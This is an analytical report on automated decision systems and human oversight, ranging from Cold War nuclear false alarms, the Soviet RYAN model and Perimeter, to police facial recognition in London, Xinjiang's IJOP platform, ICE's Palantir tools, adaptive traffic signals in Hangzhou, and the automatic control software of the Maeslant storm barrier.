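Hart and Goldwater flatly denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. In 1985, however, a GAO witness told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These statements can both be true, because starting a bomber's engines is a premature reaction, but senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before an attack.

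Neither statement deals well with what the Soviet Union might have done. American staff might correctly recognise a false warning and still alarm the officers watching them from Moscow. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

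The sources are good on the sequence of events but weaker on how safe the system was, because all three accounts depend heavily on the people whose performance was in question. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, and in his memo he even suggested what to tell Congress and the press. Hart and Goldwater were outsiders, but they and their staff relied on briefings and interviews with defence officials and the Air Force. GAO worked largely from NORAD documents.

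Some well-known details are doubtful. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert in November 1979, but according to Brown's memo, nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. In a popular story, Brzezinski was about to wake Carter to discuss retaliation when he learned in a last phone call that the alarm was false. The story comes second-hand from a memoir by Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's staff. The National Security Archive dates the story to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., which fits the story's phone call at three in the morning, but the uncertain date makes the story poor evidence of how close anyone came to war.

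Even the faulty chip explanation is not quite certain. Brown told Carter in July 1980 that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests, but the senators reported that NORAD had reproduced the fault on 6 June. Perhaps the fault recurred once and never again, which is common with electronic faults and makes them difficult to prove.

### Computers that NORAD could not replace

NORAD also had a form of supplier dependence, imposed by its own government. In 1970, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered it to use the military's standard command computers. GAO found that these did not meet NORAD's needs and recommended an exemption, but the Joint Chiefs had not granted one by May 1981. The upgrade, shared by eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, ran more than three years late and cost $80 million to $100 million more than planned. A full replacement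 was not due until 1988.

GAO traced the delays to divided management and the unsuitable computers, but blamed the false alarms on poor procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. Hart and Goldwater wanted to exempt the system from the normal rules for buying computers. GAO disagreed because it found no evidence that the rules had caused either problem. NORAD fixed the particular faults behind the alarms within months, but was still running the system years later. In 1985, GAO found that false reports were continuing and that parts of the system were increasingly obsolete.

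### RYAN: a computer model of a fear

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used a computer for a much vaguer judgment. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders worried that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. The programme meant to detect one is known as RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for "(surprise) nuclear missile attack". A special KGB unit managed its computer model, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review declassified in 2015. The model compared the strength of the two sides and was supposed to warn Soviet leaders if their position had become so weak that striking first might be justified.

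Passages of the review that appear in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped it decide when to launch a nuclear war* mention a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements. The simplest model of this kind multiplies each indicator by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x is the value of an indicator, such as the number of bombers on alert, and w is the importance that an analyst gives it. The arithmetic is objective, but the choice of indicators and weights is not. An analyst who already expects an attack will tend to choose indicators of an attack.

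A score can also rise because people are looking harder. Suppose there are 100 possible signs of war preparations, and each has a 10% chance of appearing in any week for innocent reasons. An intelligence office that watches for 20 of them should expect to find two a week. If headquarters becomes worried and orders it to watch for all 100, it should expect to find ten. At one point per sign, the score rises fivefold although nothing else has changed. The KGB told its offices abroad to give signs of a surprise attack the highest priority. This does not show that its model's score rose for this reason, but anyone who builds such a model has to guard against the error.

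The model could inform Soviet leaders but not launch anything, and historians disagree about whether it even did much to inform them. The dispute centres on Able Archer 83, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons. A review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". When the review came out, the National Security Archive (2015) presented it as proof that the war scare was real.

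Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, using archives in former Soviet-bloc countries, that RYAN was a young research project in November 1983, nowhere near operational, and that it remained a research project for many years. He also denies that Soviet leaders ever considered striking first during the exercise. In July 1981, for example, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, told his East German counterpart that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Miles names several historians who also reject the story of a near disaster, including Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny, but he lists more who accept it.

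The advisory board has the better evidence that important Soviet leaders were afraid, while Miles's archives are the better source on the state of the computer programme. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews, though the interviews were with American and British officials. It also relied on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had defected to Britain. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* adds an intelligence report of fully armed Soviet fighters on alert at an East German base. They were on air-defence alert, which fits a fear of being attacked better than a plan to attack. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the computer programme to 1979, but it could have existed for years before it worked.

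RYAN therefore suggests that officials may automate a fear they already have, but it is weak evidence that a government came to depend on a computer's judgment. Analysts in Washington, by contrast, twice dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda in 1984, with far more confidence than the evidence allowed. The advisory board wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it was, and then ask how much harm would follow if they wrongly rejected it. A model that produces only a single score does not show the competing explanations, their likelihoods, or the harm that could follow from rejecting them.

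The American officers in charge of Able Archer saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to respond. The board thought they were right but noted that they had acted on instinct, because nobody had warned them that Soviet thinking might have changed.

### Perimeter and the decision made in advance

Soviet leaders also feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response. According to the National Security Archive, they built a system called Perimeter, which could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike if certain conditions were met, including nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the political and military leadership. A few people in a deep bunker could then launch special rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in silos.

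Perimeter kept humans in the loop, because a strike still needed the crew in the bunker. But the crew would have been much less able to check a warning than the staff at SAC, who could phone NORAD and look at a second set of data. Perimeter was meant for a situation in which the crew could not reach anyone. The leaders would have made most of the decision years earlier, when they chose the conditions for a strike, and the crew would have had little information to help them question it.

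This account comes mainly from *The Dead Hand*, a book by the journalist David Hoffman. The system may have operated into the early 1990s, but outsiders cannot establish how it developed or how much freedom the crew had unless Russia releases its files.

### What the record leaves out

Nobody can work out from these cases how often such systems fail. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers and communications equipment, and its spokesmen could only guess that this happened two or three times a year. The public heard about the November alarm because somebody leaked it. A smaller false alarm, on 28 May 1980, remained unknown until the National Security Archive published a heavily censored memo about it in 2012. The archive also fought for twelve years to obtain the review of the war scare. Alarms that staff handled quietly, and systems that worked, were much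 less likely to become public.

The record is also biased in favor of the staff who watched the screens, because if they had ever mistaken a false alarm for an attack and retaliated, there might be no archive to read. The four second-stage calls of 1979 and 1980 all ended well, but staff who judged only half of such cases correctly would still get four in a row right one time in sixteen. Investigators' explanation of how the staff found the errors is a better reason for confidence, but it applies only where there is a second source to check.

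Security agencies that use software to pick out people rather than missiles often lack such a source. A false missile alarm is also exposed within about half an hour, when no missile lands, but if software wrongly marks someone as a suspect, nothing may ever prove it wrong.

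## Surveillance systems in use

When a police camera in London flags a face, an officer can compare the photograph on the police list with the person walking past. This gives the officer a second source, much as satellite data let the staff at SAC overrule NORAD's computers. An officer who gets a name from a database has less to check it against, especially if the software picked that name because of behaviour that is not a crime.

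British police use live facial recognition, Chinese authorities built a policing platform for the Xinjiang region, and US immigration officers use software from the American data company Palantir. All three systems follow much the same steps.

### From a camera to an arrest

1. Collection: cameras, phones or officials gather data about people. A camera records everyone who passes, wanted or not.
2. Linking: software or a clerk decides which records belong to the same person. People share names, move house and lend each other phones, so this is harder than it sounds. If the software is right about 99% of 10 million people, 100,000 files still contain mistakes.
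3. Matching or scoring: matching compares a record with a list of known people. Scoring estimates how suspicious someone is, so it can pick out people nobody was looking for.
4. Alert: the software notifies an officer if a result passes a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts but misses more people.
5. Action: an officer decides whether to stop, question or arrest someone.

The table shows who does what. The information on Xinjiang comes from Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang* (2019). The information on ELITE, a Palantir tool, comes from 404 Media's *ELITE*, a news report based on internal agency material and an official's testimony.

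| Step | Live facial recognition, London | Platform in Xinjiang, 2017–2019 | ELITE, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Automatic | Partly by officials using a phone app | Existing records, such as warrants |
| Linking | Police staff put together a list of photographs | Automatic | Largely automatic |
| Matching or scoring | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic score for each address |
| Alert | Automatic | Names go to local governments | Officers open a map of possible targets |
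| Action | An officer compares the faces and decides | Officials investigate and decide | Officers decide where to go |

A person makes the final decision in every column. The protection this provides depends on how many alerts are wrong and what the person can check.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose an agency monitors 10 million people to find 100 who are planning an attack. Its software detects 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Then

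true alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90,

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000,

share of alerts that are right = 90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Although the software clears 99.9% of innocent people, more than 99% of its alerts are wrong. Detecting all 100 attackers instead of 90 would raise the share of correct alerts to only 1%. At ten minutes per alert, officers would need about 1,700 hours to check them all. If they wrongly upheld 1% of the false alerts, 100 innocent people would remain under suspicion alongside the 90 attackers.

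A larger share of alerts would be correct if the agency already had photographs of the 100 attackers. Face-matching software compares each passer-by with every photograph on a list, so false alerts increase with the length of the list. Suppose one comparison in 10 million produces a false match. A list of 10,000 photographs would then falsely flag about 0.1% of passers-by, as before. A list of only the 100 attackers would falsely flag about 0.001%, or 100 people instead of 10,000, and nearly half of all alerts would be correct.

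An agency can only use a short list if it knows whom it is looking for, so a system that scores behaviour to find unknown attackers can't benefit from one.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, publishes figures for each deployment of its live facial recognition (LFR) cameras. The entries in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) from 6 January to 7 September total 248 deployments and about 4.07 million faces. The software compared each face with a watchlist of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people. It produced 2,435 alerts, of which officers confirmed 13 as false, and the deployments led to 1,266 arrests. The face counts are estimates, and someone who passes the cameras repeatedly may be counted more than once.

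About 99.5% of the alerts were therefore right, or 98% if some 40 alerts that the Met lists as true but unconfirmed were all wrong. This is far better than the 0.9% in the example, mainly because the software falsely flagged only one face in about 313,000. At the example's rate of one in 1,000, London would have had about 4,100 false alerts, and only 37% of its alerts would have been right. Targets were also more common in London, where about one face in 1,700 set off a correct alert, compared with one attacker per 100,000 people in the example.

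The log doesn't record wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. To measure how often the software misses people, the police could put volunteers' photographs on a watchlist, send the volunteers past the cameras and count how many the software detects.

Accurate software can also be a poor use of police time. British Transport Police, which covers the railways, deployed live facial recognition 18 times at London stations in 2026 and got one alert, which was false. The deployments cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Police in Western Australia use the same face-matching algorithm.

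| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | Faces per alert | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, January–September 2026 | 4.07 million | 2,435 | About 1,700 | 1,266 |
| Western Australia Police, trial | Over 900,000 | 209 | About 4,300 | 79 in the first three months |
| British Transport Police, February–July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | Over 500,000 | None from alerts |

The results of the last two forces probably differ because of who was on the list, who walked past or how high the threshold was. Results also vary within a force. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows that cameras in the city centre scanned 7,397 faces on 5 January 2026 and produced eight alerts, while cameras at the airport nine days later scanned 12,113 and produced two.

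#### The arguments over the cameras

The police argue that the cameras find dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, over a quarter of them for offences involving violence against women and girls. One man arrested at the Notting Hill Carnival had been wanted since 2015. The Met also reports that no false alert led to an arrest. Of the ten people wrongly flagged that year, officers spoke to six for less than five minutes each and did not stop the other four.

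Arrest counts don't show how many of these people the police would have caught anyway. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition. The best-known claim about its effect on crime comes from Croydon in south London, where the Met used fixed cameras instead of a van for six months. The Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the Met had not released the full evaluation. Attributing the fall to the cameras would require at least a comparison with similar town centres that had none.

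The civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that the police scan millions of people to find a few, and that most of those flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is partly because the watchlist includes people who are free but must obey court orders. In one Metropolitan Police example, an alert led officers to check a registered sex offender's phone. He was using a private browser, which his court order banned, and he went to prison. In the 2026 log, about half of the alerts led to an arrest. In Brixton on 14 May, cameras scanned nearly 40,000 faces and produced 25 alerts, of which 15 led to arrests, two had other outcomes and eight led to no action.

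The effect on black Londoners is harder to judge. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25 were black, but that the Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its significance depends on how many of the ten one would expect to be black, given who walked past and who was on the watchlist. If the expected share was half, eight or more would occur by chance about once in 18 times, but if it was 40%, only about once in 80. The Met's claim therefore holds only if the expected share was close to half or higher.

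Civil-liberties groups also worry about a chilling effect, in which people avoid protests and other lawful activities because they expect the police to identify them. Deployment logs can't measure this effect because they don't count people who stayed at home. Majority public support doesn't rule out the effect either, because the people most likely to stay at home may be among those who oppose the technology. The Met reports that 85% of Londoners back the cameras, and POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, cites a Home Office finding that 64% of the public support police facial recognition and 11% oppose it.

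False alerts are rare enough that the debate should probably focus on scale. Ben Russell, who leads national policing on facial recognition, wants forces to share a national watchlist of serious offenders, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*. Each force now compiles its own list before a deployment and typically discards it afterwards. Doubling London's list might raise false alerts from 13 to 26, which is still a small number, but it would also double the number of people the police could find simply because they walked down a street.

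London's Metropolitan Police could still look for wanted people without facial recognition cameras. Most deployments of the camera van last only four to six hours, and officers then go back to other methods. To learn what it loses during these breaks, the Met would have to compare similar areas with and without the van. The Met plans fixed cameras across the West End and Soho, which would end the regular breaks there.

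### Searching photographs after a crime

British police rely far more on retrospective facial recognition than on the live kind. Investigators compare a picture, such as one from a shop's security camera, with photographs of people previously held in custody. Police make more than 300,000 of these search requests a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, and officers have been able to search the national database since 2013.

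In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the police inspectorate HMICFRS credits the software with quickly identifying suspects and missing or dead people. Officers no longer need to compare images by hand, and they make fewer media appeals to the public. The inspectorate praises the time saved, but police may be losing their ability to identify people without the software as a result.

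The review of matches is weaker than the police argument for live cameras might suggest. A match is only a lead, and investigators are supposed to find other evidence before they act. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal standard for identifying someone. The respondents were only 13% of eligible users, so the true share could be quite different. Inspectors also found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Big Brother Watch cites the case of a man whom police wrongly arrested and held for nine hours. These cases look like automation bias, though a badly trained officer might also rely too heavily on a tip from a member of the public.

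Police forces are supposed to catch such errors by auditing a sample of their searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two of the 43 forces in England and Wales audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none. Training has gaps as well. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the data-protection regulator found the Met did not refresh its live facial recognition training or officially record who had completed it.

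Nobody knows how much losing this software would harm police investigations. Inspectors found that forces generally could not show it had improved their performance. A force could measure its effect by giving similar unsolved cases to two teams, only one of which has the software, and comparing how many correct identifications each team makes and how many hours it needs.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

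In Xinjiang, Chinese authorities used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to decide whom to investigate, without starting from a short list of wanted people. The software combines data about people and flags some as potential threats. According to Human Rights Watch, the authorities detained some of the people it flagged and sent them to political education camps and other facilities. The government called its wider campaign a strike against violent terrorism. Human Rights Watch calls the surveillance illegal and the detentions arbitrary, and says the campaign subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression.

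Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the phone app that officials used to connect to the platform, taking it apart to see how it worked. The app shows which behaviour and kinds of people the system targeted. It is weaker evidence of how the central computers made their calculations, because an app normally contains only the part of a system that its users need.

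Leaked government bulletins suggest that some of the flagging relied on simple rules. Inkyfada's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019), part of the leak that journalists named the China Cables, lists at least 4,122 people who had each used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times in less than two years. According to a handwritten note, the bulletin was to go quickly to local Party secretaries so that they could arrange examinations. Applying this rule requires a large database but no machine learning, so the platform's power may have come mainly from linking records.

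Inkyfada's *IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019) states that from 19 to 25 June 2017, the platform reported 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang to local governments. Officials then sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and criminally detained 706, so about two in three lost their freedom. The prefecture figures add up to 24,612, 200 more than the stated total, so the bulletin or its translation contains at least one error.

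The prefectures treated flagged people very differently. Hotan criminally detained 542 of its 3,282 flagged people, or 17%, while the bulletin lists no criminal detentions among the 16,354 in Kashgar. Hotan sent 75% to education and training, but Kezhou sent only 28%. Either the platform flagged different kinds of people in each place or local officials used their discretion. The bulletin mentions "verification and handling work", so people were involved in the process, but a week is very little time to investigate 24,412 people properly.

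The rare-target arithmetic is hard to apply in Xinjiang because nobody can count the false alerts. An officer in London can usually check whether a face belongs to the person on the list, but a detention in Xinjiang does not show that an alert was right, because the same authorities decided who was suspicious and who needed "education". If only a few of the 24,412 people flagged were planning violence, then for the people detained, nearly all the alerts were false, even if the software followed its rules perfectly.

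The platform probably made repression on this scale cheaper and faster without being strictly necessary for it. Police can detain people without software, but reviewing information on millions of people takes many staff. If an official spent ten minutes a month on each of 13 million people, the work would occupy about 13,500 officials full time. A determined state could hire them, but they would be slower and find it much harder to notice a pattern spread across several databases. All of this evidence dates from 2017 to 2019, and the platform may work differently today.

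### Palantir's tools in US immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people for deportation, uses ELITE to choose where to send its officers. According to 404 Media, ELITE shows a map of potential targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for that person's current address. ICE uses the map to find places where it might detain many people.

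*Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of AI systems, describes ELITE much more narrowly, as a way to extract addresses from documents such as criminal records and warrants. Both descriptions can be accurate if the inventory covers only the generative AI and 404 Media describes the whole product. The inventory does not mention that the addresses end up on a map that officers use to plan raids.

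DHS presumed that ELITE was "high-impact", a label that brings minimum risk-management duties, but then determined that it was not. Yet a wrong address can bring officers to a stranger's door. If officers visit 1,000 addresses with a score of 90%, they should expect to find the wrong household at about 100, assuming the score is accurate. Outsiders can do this kind of calculation with real results from the Met's log, but not from the DHS inventory, which describes what tools are for and not how often they are wrong.

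Law enforcement was the most common use of AI in the US Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) 2025 inventory, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency, uses a large language model to summarise tips from the public and handle urgent ones faster, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. Analysts see the summary before the details. This saves time, but a misleading summary could influence how they read the rest, and an urgent tip put in the wrong category may be delayed.

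The inventory is an incomplete guide to what ICE uses. Palantir had long seemed a familiar supplier to the department but did not appear in the inventory until the 2025 edition, FedScoop reports. In a July 2026 update, the department deleted all the safeguard information for a high-impact licence-plate tool that had been operating since September 2025, according to FedScoop. The deleted fields had contained only "in-progress", so the public lost little information but still can't tell whether the department completed the safeguards.

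ICE has also hired Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, a platform meant to handle immigration cases from beginning to end. The award is worth $30 million, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir Awarded $30 Million to Build ImmigrationOS Surveillance Platform for ICE*. Supporters in the government call the platform an overdue replacement for a fragmented, manual system, as TechSpot reports, while critics worry that AI will reach deep into civilian life before courts and lawmakers can respond. Some objections concern officers' conduct more than software such as ELITE. In Minnesota, the American Civil Liberties Union has sued, alleging stops without suspicion, arrests without warrants and racial profiling, including with facial recognition, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts*.

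ICE could probably extract addresses without ELITE, because the inventory describes doing this by hand as difficult and slow but not impossible. If an officer needed 15 minutes per file, 100,000 files would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 people working for a year, which an agency of ICE's size could staff. Replacing the map would be harder, because someone would have to keep combining the records as they changed. ImmigrationOS could create much more dependence if ICE uses it to manage whole cases. A failure would then leave officers without the files they need to do the work by hand, unless ICE keeps a usable copy outside the platform.

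## Traffic signals and storm barriers that act without human approval

In London, Xinjiang and the United States, software flags people, but an officer decides what to do about them. Traffic lights stop thousands of people a day without anyone approving each red light. Near Rotterdam, a computer can close a shipping channel 360 metres wide to keep out the sea, while the staff on duty watch and intervene only if something goes wrong. Both systems belong near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts without human approval. They differ in how much time people have to intervene and in what happens if the machine stops working.

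### How traffic lights adapt

A junction that gives every direction a green light once every 90 seconds completes 960 cycles a day. In a city with 128 such junctions, people would have to approve almost 123,000 cycles a day if each cycle needed approval. Engineers therefore set the rules in advance, and control-room staff watch for faults.

The cycle length is the time a junction takes to serve every direction once, and the split divides that time between the directions. The offset is the delay between the green light at one junction and the green light at the next. If drivers take 30 seconds to get from one to the other, an offset of 30 seconds lets them through both without stopping. Adaptive signals, which cities have used for decades, keep adjusting these settings to the traffic that cameras or detectors in the road measure, for example by giving a busy direction four more seconds in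 the next cycle.

The max-pressure rule chooses each green light afresh. As Zeng, Yu and colleagues explain in *CityLight* (2024), it favours the movement with the largest difference between the vehicles coming in and the vehicles going out. In its simplest form,

pressure = cars waiting − cars on the road ahead.

| Direction | Cars waiting | Cars on the road ahead | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North–south | 12 | 9 | 3 |
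| East–west | 8 | 1 | 7 |

If cars cross at the same rate in both directions, east–west gets the green light even though its queue is shorter, because the north–south drivers would only join another queue and some might block the junction. If five east–west cars then cross and nothing else changes, the east–west pressure falls to 3 − 6 = −3, so north–south goes next.

The rule needs only local counts, and anyone who has them can work out what the lights will do. It can still be unfair to some drivers. A single car on a side street with an empty road ahead creates a pressure of one, and it could wait all evening while the main road's pressure stays at five. Engineers can add a maximum wait, but the rule would still fail if a broken detector registered the side street as empty.

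### Hangzhou's City Brain

City Brain, a platform from the technology company Alibaba, adjusts traffic lights in Hangzhou, in eastern China, using live traffic and weather data. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports that the platform controlled the lights at 128 junctions for a year, and that the average speed on those roads rose by 15.3%. The article quotes a city police official and an Alibaba executive but cites no study.

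At that speed, a ten-minute drive takes about 8 minutes 40 seconds. The police official said travel time "was cut to half", which would require cars to go twice as fast. He may have meant one road or one kind of journey.

The larger problem is that the article doesn't compare these roads with any others. Average speed could also have risen because a new metro line opened, or because the city chose roads that had just had an unusually bad year. China Daily's *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018) reports the city's claim that it fell from among China's three most congested cities in 2015 to 48th within a year of the pilot's launch in April 2016. Hangzhou could also have dropped in the ranking because other cities got worse. The same article says City Brain came into wider use in running the city in July 2017, so most of the fall probably came while the project was still a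 pilot.

An ambulance trial in October 2018 offers slightly better evidence. Police sent an ambulance seven kilometres through 21 sets of lights while City Brain planned its route. The trip took about 14 minutes instead of nearly half an hour. District police had run more than 60 field tests of this kind and called the results satisfactory. The trial suggests the system can clear a path for one vehicle, which may well save lives. It doesn't show how long drivers on the crossing roads had to wait, or whether the system helps when every driver wants priority.

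In a later study, *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, Guo and Leong (2025) find that traffic became more efficient in the pilot corridors and that emergency response times fell markedly, but they do not quantify either gain in their summary. They also describe continuing problems with public trust, data governance and connections to older traffic systems.

A city could reliably measure the effect of new signal software by dividing its junctions into 20 districts and randomly choosing ten each week to use it while the rest use the old timetable. Whole districts would work better than single junctions because speeding up one junction also affects traffic at its neighbours. After a few months, the difference in journey times would show how much the software helps, and so how much the city would lose without it.

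### Signals trained by trial and error

Neither news report explains whether City Brain learned to choose its green lights or followed rules written by engineers. Much academic work on signal control uses reinforcement learning, the same scored trial and error that could train a pump controller in simulation. In June 2024, Zeng and colleagues wrote that no city had put a signal controller trained this way into real use and that cities still relied on rule-based methods.

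Zeng and colleagues faulted earlier research on traffic-signal controllers for its unrealistic simulations. Most earlier controllers handled only tens of junctions, and researchers had tested the larger ones on regular grids of identical junctions. *CityLight* trains one controller for all junctions, using each junction's queues, current green light and number of lanes, along with information about neighbouring junctions. The training score also includes the neighbours' results, so that a junction is not rewarded for sending too much traffic to the next. In simulations with up to tens of thousands of real junction layouts, Zeng and colleagues report an overall gain of 11.66% in throughput, the amount of traffic that gets through.

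Their statement about real-world use is now more than two years old, and a single installation since then would make it out of date. It was also hard to verify at the time, because a vendor can sell a learned controller without publishing how it works. Still, it suggests that in 2024 most traffic lights used the older kind of automation.

### What happens when the signals fail

Traffic lights have an unusually good fallback. A junction that loses contact with the central computer can run on a stored timetable. If its own controller fails, the lights can flash or go dark, and drivers take turns or follow a police officer's directions. Traffic slows at each step but keeps moving, at least until a power cut darkens more junctions than the police can staff.

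A city can still come to depend on adaptive signals. If they let the roads carry 10% more cars and drivers fill that space over several years, the old signal timetable would cause worse jams than it did before the city bought the software. Engineers also have to keep revising the timetable to match current traffic.

Police may also come to rely on the cameras. In Hangzhou, the system used road cameras and mobile maps, and a deputy chief of the district's public security bureau directed the ambulance trials and followed them from the bureau's command centre. Counting cars requires no names or number plates, but the same pictures may contain both. A city can limit this risk by having each camera send only a count. If police start using the pictures to trace suspects, replacing the traffic system would also disrupt investigations, so the city would have to consider surveillance when deciding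 how to manage congestion.

### Why a computer closes the Maeslant barrier

A green light at the wrong moment usually delays drivers by a minute, but the Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam and Dordrecht from storm surges, in which wind drives the sea up against the coast. Its two hollow steel gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, rest in docks on either bank of the New Waterway, the shipping route between Rotterdam and the North Sea. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that manages the country's main roads and waterways, has operated the barrier since 1997.

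The design allowed the barrier to fail at most once in 1,000 requests to close. *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025) reports that this limit led the contractor to choose a fully automatic procedure to avoid human error. CGI, which built the decision software, puts the human error rate at one wrong decision in 1,000. Human error alone would therefore use up the whole allowance, leaving none for failed pumps or motors. The software was supposed to wrongly leave the barrier open no more than once in 100,000 times.

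CGI calls its figure for human error scientifically proven but cites no study, and no single rate could fit every decision. An exhausted officer with two minutes to act will make more mistakes than a team with all day and several forecasts to compare. If two people each erred once in 1,000 decisions, independently of each other, both would be wrong only once in a million, but in practice they might well be relying on the same faulty forecast.

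Rijkswaterstaat also had to consider the port, because a closure costs shipping millions of euros, according to CGI. An official deciding during a storm would face pressure both to close the barrier and to keep it open. Kharoubi, van den Boomen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Asset management for storm surge barriers* that Rijkswaterstaat and the port agreed in advance on the conditions for closing, which became part of Dutch water law. This avoids arguments at a critical moment. Soviet leaders also made their decision beforehand with Perimeter, but the Dutch published their conditions and kept staff who could check the situation during the storm.

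### The closing rule and the checks on the software

The software, known by its Dutch initials as BOS, closes the barrier if it forecasts a water level of more than 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht. Both are heights above the Dutch reference level, which is close to average sea level. BOS collects weather and water readings and, according to CGI, recalculates the expected levels every ten minutes. To close the barrier, it floods the docks so that the gates float, moves the gates into the channel, and lets water into them until they sink to the bottom.

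BOS informs people at several points but does not need their confirmation to proceed. Under one rule, for example, it must message the harbour control centre before it raises the water in the docks. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues write in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods* that they first thought the centre had to confirm, but experts on the system explained that BOS issues a warning and continues if no confirmation arrives in time.

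CGI estimated that proving the software reliable enough by testing would take at least 2,000 years, so its engineers also used formal methods, which describe a program in mathematical language precise enough to reason about. They used a notation called Z to define what each function does to the data, and a language called Promela to describe the order in which parts of the system exchange messages. A program called Spin then checked the possible orders for errors. Such a check can reveal, for instance, that two computers could end up waiting for each other forever, which an ordinary test might miss because it happens only with certain timing.

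Goorden and colleagues found that the engineers had not formalised the rules on when and how to operate the barrier, which existed only as ordinary text. The text did not always give reasons for the steps it listed, so the researchers had to ask experts which steps were essential. The researchers then wrote part of the rules as 95 precise requirements, such as that the dock doors may open only when the water in the dock has fully risen. A computer used these requirements to work out, within seconds, which commands BOS could safely give in each of about eight million situations.

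In *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software*, Visscher checked another program, which moves the barrier's arms. He modelled it from a document of over 500 pages and tested 17 properties, including how the program behaves when sensors fail. He had to leave out a few situations because they produced too many combinations.

Such proofs cover only the requirements that somebody thought to write down. A program can meet all of them and still close the barrier too late because the forecast was wrong.

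### From one failure in 1,000 to one in 10

Soon after the barrier opened, experts at Rijkswaterstaat began to doubt that it met its reliability target. In *Beheer en onderhoud Maeslantkering* (March 2000), van den Bunt and van Manen reviewed the barrier's reliability for the agency and whether there were enough staff to maintain it. According to Mooyaart, a full recalculation in 2003 put the chance of a failed closure at about one in 10, a hundred times the design limit.

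Part of the difference came from how analysts counted software errors. The designers had estimated one failure probability for all the software tasks together, while the new analysis estimated one for each task, and even the lowest of these was higher than the designers' total. Small probabilities add up over many tasks. For example, if a closure needed 50 tasks and each failed independently once in 1,000 times, about one closure in 20 would fail. The designers had also assumed a first-rate safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up. Kharoubi and colleagues called the assumptions about software and about people's part in operating the barrier unrealistic.

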